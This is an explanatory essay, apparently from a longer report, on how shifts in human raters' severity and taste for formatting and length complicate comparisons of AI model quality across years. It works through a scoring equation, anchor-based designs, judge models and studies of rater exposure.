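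No arena seems to have published an experiment like this. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to questions from Chatbot Arena so that one version used more of a feature, such as lists. They also had the plainer version rewritten, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority verdict counted.

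Reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, chose the more structured version about nine times in ten. The human majority disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs, so it must have preferred the structured version in roughly three-quarters of pairs or more. In ordinary training data, where the answers also differ in content, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer had lists. Formatting by itself seems to change choices, probably by a lot when the answers are otherwise similar.

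The experiment probably overstates the effect on an arena. Participants were told to pay close attention to formatting as well as content, an instruction Arena's voters don't get. The rewriting also sometimes changed the content. In one sample pair for length, the longer answer about exercise adds jogging, cycling and a recommended 30 minutes a day, so a reader may prefer it for those details rather than its length.

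Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *JudgmentBench*, a study with lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and lawyers chose the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time. The better documents were usually longer, so the team generated new versions of the weaker ones to reverse which document in each pair was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The team estimates that about 66% of the above-chance preference for better documents is associated with length. If that held for all the comparisons, length would be associated with about 11 of the 16.9 points above 50%. But lengthening a weaker document may also make it cover more of the law, and Yang and colleagues warn against treating the whole figure as bias.

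A cleaner experiment would leave every word unchanged and alter only the bold text, headers and line breaks. It would measure how much formatting affects votes, but it would not settle whether a leaderboard should remove that effect. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from teaching materials. Researchers could check whether formatting also helps people understand AI answers by testing their comprehension of each version.

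Saved pairs of this kind would be good for measuring changes in raters' taste, because their content and formatting would stay fixed. With about 1,000 independent judgments from comparable raters in each round, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 66% in how often people choose the formatted version.

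## What each design can and cannot separate

One equation shows how the designs in the earlier cases relate to each other. If $S_i(t)$ is the average score that raters in period $t$ give to output $i$, then

$$S_i(t) = a(t) + q_i + b(t)\,s_i$$

The severity term $a(t)$ falls when raters become harsher. The output's quality $q_i$ and amount of style $s_i$ don't change over time. Taste, $b(t)$, is the number of points raters give for each unit of style. The equation simplifies a lot by treating style as a single number, although LMSYS measured four features, and by assuming that raters always give quality the same weight.

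When a rater compares two outputs side by side, severity applies equally to both and cancels out, so the choice depends on the difference in quality plus taste times the difference in style.

### A small drift that hides a large one

Suppose raters score an old model's plain answer in 2023 and again in 2026, when they also score a new model's answer that uses headings and lists. Over that period, the severity term falls from 0 to −0.5, and taste rises from 0.2 to 0.6 points per unit of style.

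| | Quality | Style | Score in 2023 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain old answer | 5.0 | 1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| New answer | 5.5 | 3 | – | 6.8 |

The real gain in quality is 0.5 points. Rating at release compares the new answer's 2026 score with the old answer's 2023 score and gives a gain of 1.6. With subscripts 1 for 2023 and 2 for 2026, that gain is

$$(a_2 - a_1) + (q_{new} - q_{old}) + (b_2 s_{new} - b_1 s_{old}) = -0.5 + 0.5 + 1.6$$

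A joint rating compares the two 2026 scores and gives a gain of 1.7:

$$(q_{new} - q_{old}) + b_2\,(s_{new} - s_{old}) = 0.5 + 1.2$$

Differences in severity have cancelled out, but 1.2 of the 1.7 points come from style. Raters with 2023 taste would have given the same difference in style only 0.4 points, so the other 0.8 come from the change in taste.

A developer who tried both methods would get 1.6 and 1.7, and might conclude that standards had hardly moved. The old answer's scores would seem to confirm it, since they fell by only 0.1. But that small change is the sum of two larger ones:

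$$(a_2 - a_1) + (b_2 - b_1)\,s_{old} = -0.5 + 0.4$$

A single anchor gives one number, which isn't enough to determine two unknowns. Correcting for drift doesn't help, because subtracting the anchor's change of −0.1 from the gain of 1.6 gives 1.7, the same as the joint rating.

### Choosing anchors by style

Suppose the archive also contains an answer from 2023 with as many headings and lists as the new one. It has a quality of 5.0 and a style of 3, and its score rises from 5.6 to 6.3. One unchanged answer has lost 0.1 points and another has gained 0.7, which a change in severity alone can't explain. Dividing the difference between these changes by the difference in style gives the change in taste:

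$$b_2 - b_1 = \frac{0.7 - (-0.1)}{3 - 1} = 0.4$$

The change in the plain answer's rating then implies that the severity term fell by 0.5. Subtracting the effect of the changed taste from the joint rating leaves a gain of 1.7 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.9 points, judged by the taste of 2023.

Comparing the new answer and the plain old answer with the formatted old answer gives the same figure. In 2026 raters score the new answer 0.5 points above the formatted old answer, and taste doesn't affect that gap because both have the same amount of style. In 2023 raters scored the formatted old answer 0.4 points above the plain one. The two gaps add up to 0.9. Severity cancels in both because each comparison takes place within one period.

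If the old answers are in many styles, a developer can plot each answer's change in score against its style and fit a line, whose slope is the change in taste. Adding more old answers in the same plain style would not split the −0.1 into its parts.

The estimated change in severity depends on which level of style counts as zero. If the developer sets zero at the new answer's level, the plain old answer has a style of −2, and the severity term appears to rise by 0.7 instead of falling by 0.5. Both versions describe the same scores, because raters became harsher on plain answers and more generous to formatted ones. The change in taste and the gain of 0.9 are the same either way.

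Separating taste from severity also takes more ratings. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the typical error in a single score was 1.585 points. If 100 people scored each answer in each period with errors of that size, each average would have a standard error of about 0.16. The estimate of 0.8 points due to changed taste combines four such averages, so its standard error would be about 0.32. Using ten stored answers in each style would reduce that to about 0.10, if the errors are independent. The two periods can use different raters because each pool's strictness cancels, but the pools may also differ in taste by chance.

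A developer starting an archive today should therefore save answers in several styles, including some that its current model doesn't normally use, and have people rate them now, because present-day ratings can't be collected later. These answers are easy to produce by asking for a different length or format in the prompt.

Even good anchors can't recover the quality gain of 0.5, because that requires knowing how strongly raters favoured formatting, not only how much that preference changed. The 2023 raters scored the formatted old answer 0.4 points above the plain one, but they would have given the same scores if they had been indifferent to formatting and the formatted answer had been better. Separating these two explanations would require a randomised formatting trial of the kind Zilinskas and colleagues call for.

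### The designs side by side

| Design | Case | What stays the same | What the result contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating at release | A-level grades from different decades | Only the scale | Quality gap, change in severity, and style as each period valued it |
| Joint rating | Translations from 2007 and 2012 | Raters and period | Quality gap, and style gap at present taste |
| One anchor | The repeated human-written idea of Zhang and colleagues | One output | Change in severity plus the effect of changed taste on that output |
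| Several anchors in similar styles | Trend scoring, if pupils' answers vary little in style | Many outputs | The same sum, with less noise |
| Anchors chosen for different styles | Apparently none so far | Many outputs of known style | Change in severity and change in taste, separately |
| Frozen models | Arena votes studied by Chen and colleagues | Model versions | As with anchors, plus changes in prompts and server settings |
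| Style control | Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA | Measured style, by calculation | Quality gap, plus any style the regression misses |

In the worked example, style control could recover the true gain of 0.5 if the regression used only 2026 ratings and correctly estimated that year's taste at 0.6. A regression on equal numbers of ratings from both years would estimate taste at about 0.4 and leave a gain of 0.9, which matches the gain by 2023 taste only by coincidence.

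Scoring guides in school tests are meant to keep $b(t)$ close to zero, so a single kind of anchor is much more informative there than in an open preference vote.

### Where the anchors mislead

The equation accounts for changes in how raters value style but not in how they value substance. Suppose that the formatted old answer also contains a useful warning that the plain one leaves out, and that raters in 2026 give 0.8 points more for such warnings than raters in 2023 did. The scores of the two anchors would move apart by 0.8 points even if taste in style hadn't changed. The developer would then subtract 0.8 points for a change in taste in style, when raters had actually come to care more about content. Using two versions of the same answer, with and without formatting, avoids this problem.

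The archive may also have no answers in the new model's style. If the new answer had a style of 5, the developer would have to assume that the linear trend in taste continues beyond the range of the old answers. With 100 raters and only the two anchors, the standard error of the corrected gain would rise from about 0.32 to 0.59. If the new answer has a feature that no old answer has, such as emoji, the old scores contain no information about what raters in 2023 would have thought of it.

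Raters may also recognise old answers, for example by a stock phrase that assistants no longer use, and knowing where a text comes from can affect how people judge it. According to Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025), Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals had 556 people choose between an original text and an AI model's attempt at the same style, sometimes with the author labels swapped. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that the labels changed how often people chose the same texts by 13.7 percentage points. The effect on stored outputs may be smaller, because "human" and "AI" are probably more loaded labels than "old model" and "new model".

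Anchors can't correct for raters marking down answers they recognise as old. Suppose raters take 0.3 points off each one. Both old answers then score 0.3 lower in 2026, the joint rating shows a gain of 2.0 instead of 1.7, and the corrected gain is 1.2 instead of 0.9. The estimated change in taste is still right, but the 0.3-point deduction looks like extra severity. A developer could test for recognition by adding new answers that imitate the old phrasing. If raters mark those down too, they are reacting to the signs of age.

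Stored answers that have gone out of date have the same effect on the ratings, because a new model has the advantage of knowing the current facts. That advantage matters to someone who needs an answer today, but it is weak evidence that the new model reasons or writes better. It is safer to use prompts whose correct answers don't depend on the date, such as requests to solve an equation or shorten a supplied text.

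### The comparison that nobody can run

If raters from 2023 could have scored the new answer, they would have given it 5.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.1 points. Subtracting the old answer's 5.2 gives the gain of 0.9. But the new answer didn't exist in 2023, and those raters have since had three more years of experience with AI. Anchors give only an estimate of the missing score. A developer could also try to replace the 2023 raters with a model trained on their votes, or with present-day people who have had little contact with AI.

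A *judge model* is a language model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If it learns only from votes cast in 2023, those votes can't reflect later tastes. The underlying language model still could, so it should also date from 2023.

The main difficulty is that the judge model must rate answers unlike those it learned from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, explains that such models may have to extrapolate when styles, lengths or formats were rare in the comparison data. *MetaRM* (2024) reports a related problem within a single training run, where the judge model could no longer distinguish between answers to the same prompt as the language model's answers changed. Old votes and old anchors share this limitation, because neither covers a style that nobody had seen at the time.

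Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, measured how well judge models handle newer models' answers in mathematics. They trained nine judges, using three base models and three training methods, on answers from weaker models that solved about 25% of competition-style problems per attempt. They tested the judges on answers from stronger models that solved about 45%. The answers came in pairs, one correct and one incorrect. All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

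The experiment doesn't show whether such a judge would favour new models over old ones, because both answers in each pair came from the same model. The judges also learned from correct answers rather than human votes, so taste played no part. Retraining on stronger models' answers raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points, but that isn't possible here because there are no 2023 votes on answers from 2026. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, by up to 10.2 points. Having the new model answer the prompts from the 2023 votes would therefore help.

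A judge that scores each answer separately may be worse than one that compares two answers directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a separate score depends on which other answers were in the training data, and that a model comparing pairs should depend on them much less. This holds fully only in an ideal case, and the paper notes that a pairwise model trained on limited data may still depend on the other answers in that data.

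A judge model may also favor different answers than the voters it learned from. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained judge models on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on each other's answers. Early in training, the model predicted the vote correctly in 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. It relied on length and formatting more than the voters did, though this decreased with more data and larger models.

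A judge trained too briefly on votes from 2023 could exaggerate how much those voters liked style. If it gave style a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the estimated gain in the worked example would be 1.3 points instead of 0.9. Developers can check for this by comparing the effect of style on the judge's verdicts with its effect on the voters' choices, using 2023 votes held out of training.

When Wang and colleagues tested their judge models on Arena votes, more training data didn't improve the predictions. They suspect that the voters' preferences about things like length conflicted with what the models had learned. Even after further training on other preference data, and with style features added to the prediction, the judge models' predictions matched Arena votes only about 63% to 69% of the time. Averaging over thousands of answers would remove random errors but not a consistent preference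 for one model's style.

Good results on held-out votes aren't enough to trust such a judge. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that strong models trained on preference labels from weaker ones could look successful on familiar data and still fail to transfer to other preference datasets. A harder test would be to leave the strongest model of 2023 out of the training data and check whether the judge predicts people's votes on that model from the same months. The judge would already have learned those voters' taste, so only the answers would be new to it.

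### Raters who have used little AI

If exposure to AI is what changes taste, people who have hardly used it might still judge as raters did in 2023. But such people are becoming rare. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers for the PRISM research dataset in 2023. The share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% in November 2023 to 2.1%, or about eleven people, in September 2025. The share who used one daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

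The people who remain also differ from other raters. Someone who still avoids AI in 2026 may dislike it or have little use for it, and has probably read a good deal of AI text without asking for it. Tastes can differ widely between groups. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared literary passages by human writers and by AI models prompted with instructions and examples. For readers with a master's degree in fine arts (MFA), the odds of choosing the AI passage for quality were about an eighth of the odds of choosing the human one. College-educated general readers had odds of 1.8 to one in favour of the AI passage. Replacing one kind of rater with another could easily change scores more than three years of drift would.

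It is better to have the same people rate the stored outputs again, and PRISM-X came close to doing this. The original project had saved 68,371 ratings of answers from 21 models, along with the answers and the raters' identities. In 2025 the returning participants talked to four models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.1, and rated those conversations. If they had also rescored some of the 2023 answers, the same people would have judged the same outputs almost two years apart. Nobody seems to have published a study in which people rescored the saved answers that several versions of a chat assistant gave to a fixed set of prompts.

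Rating the stored PRISM answers again would work well for measuring whether raters have become more or less severe. It would work poorly for measuring whether their preference for length has changed, because the original project told the models to stay under 50 words. The answers could still be used to test for changes in preferences about tone or directness.

The follow-up does contain some evidence about stability. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But they may have agreed out of politeness or to seem consistent, and what people say they want can differ from what they choose. Stronger evidence is that the 2023 ratings still predicted something people liked two years later. In 2025, a model trained on everyone's pooled 2023 ratings was the favourite in 28.5% of first-round choices, compared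 with 22.0% for the same model without that training.

Length explains much of that advantage. The models trained on PRISM ratings wrote longer first answers, and each additional 100 characters raised an answer's odds of being chosen by 57%. When length was adjusted for, the advantage of the model trained on pooled ratings shrank considerably. People apparently liked longer answers in 2025, but we can't tell whether they liked them more than in 2023 unless the old answers are rated again.

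### What happens to preferences after exposure

Chen and colleagues suggest a direct test in which people use different AI systems and then all judge the same saved answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test, though a few experiments come close.

The largest is a four-week trial with 2,028 adults in the UK, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered a Llama model internally to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendly. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated each conversation on 100-point scales.

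In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the warm and cold versions, and the difference didn't change significantly over the month.

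Participants liked a warm style less after weeks of it, and they got used to a cold one. This is the opposite of the feared loop, in which people come to prefer whatever style they read most. But each person used and rated only one version, so the trial doesn't show which style either group would have chosen if offered both, and it doesn't measure taste as defined here. Although they came to like the warm style less, participants who used it reported more interest in seeking AI companionship (about 6 points more than those who used a cold one).

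A second randomised trial measured a preference before and after exposure, although not a preference between texts. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to an AI system for 28 days, and researchers asked whether they would prefer an AI or a person for discussing personal issues:

| Assigned conversations | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
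| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

A month of AI use shifted people's preferences towards AI only when they could talk to it about personal matters. The groups differed at the start, but the effect remained after controlling for initial preferences. This suggests that "exposure to AI" is too broad a category for studies that re-rate stored outputs. For example, years of using AI to write code may not change how a rater judges condolence letters.

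Other studies show strong preferences for AI text without showing that exposure caused them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote an opinion paragraph and edited an AI version of it. They preferred the AI version in 63.0% of 4,503 cases, but the study didn't measure their taste beforehand. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants tried to tell human and AI texts apart, with or without feedback on their answers. Both groups found the human text easier to read only about 30% of the time. Learning to recognise AI text didn't noticeably change how readable people found it, which slightly eases the concern that raters will judge a stored output differently if they recognise it.

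Similar questions are open for images. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* asks whether people expect AI images to look abstract and rigid because they saw so many early ones, and whether seeing newer images would correct that expectation.

### When raters are right to change their minds

Correcting for every change in standards would be a mistake if some of those changes came from raters learning to judge better. A rater in 2023 may have trusted an answer because it cited a convincing study, and by 2026 may know to check whether the study exists. If the rater finds that it doesn't and gives a lower score, they are applying the old standard with better information. The same rater would probably have given the low score in 2023 if somebody had pointed out that the citation was invented.

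That suggests that a change is legitimate, roughly, if the later rater could give the earlier one a reason that the earlier one would accept. For example, the later rater could point out an invented citation. A rater who has come to find plain paragraphs dull after years of reading bullet points would fail this test, because there is nothing in the answer to point to.

Some changes fall in between. The conference reviewers may have had good reason to stop rewarding elaborate vocabulary, since it became a weaker sign of a paper's quality once anybody could produce it. People may also need more from an assistant if they now use it for work instead of for fun. That is a good reason to raise the standard, but it doesn't mean the older answer was worse at giving its user what they wanted in 2023.

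Researchers could test part of this by giving a list of verified errors in the stored answers to a randomly chosen half of a group of inexperienced raters. If those raters score the answers as harshly as experienced raters do, while the others remain lenient, the gap came mainly from knowledge. If the list makes little difference, experienced raters probably have a higher threshold or a different taste.

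Agreement among experts is weaker evidence that they have learned something. The MFA readers agreed about quality much more than general readers did (kappa of 0.41 against 0.08), so they seem to share a standard. But most novel readers don't have that training, and whether their taste or the experts' should count depends on whom the text is for.

### Reporting a fixed and a current standard

Developers can report the gain under both the old standards and the present ones, without first deciding which changes in standards were legitimate. Statistical offices face a similar choice when they measure inflation, because the result depends on whether they price the goods people bought at the start of the period or those they bought at the end.

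In the worked example, the new answer gains 0.9 points by the old taste and 1.7 by the present one. A new answer in the same style but with a quality of only 4.5 would give a different picture:

| Quality of new answer | Gain by 2023 taste | Gain by 2026 taste |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| 4.5 | −0.1 | +0.7 |

The 5.5 answer is better by both standards, so it counts as progress regardless of when people judged it. The 4.5 answer rates higher only because standards changed. A joint rating would show a gain in both cases, so readers couldn't tell them apart.

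A fixed standard makes results from different years comparable, while a current one shows what people want now. Being older doesn't make the 2023 standard more correct. It includes whatever raters liked then for bad reasons, and 0.4 points of the 0.9-point gain are still for style.
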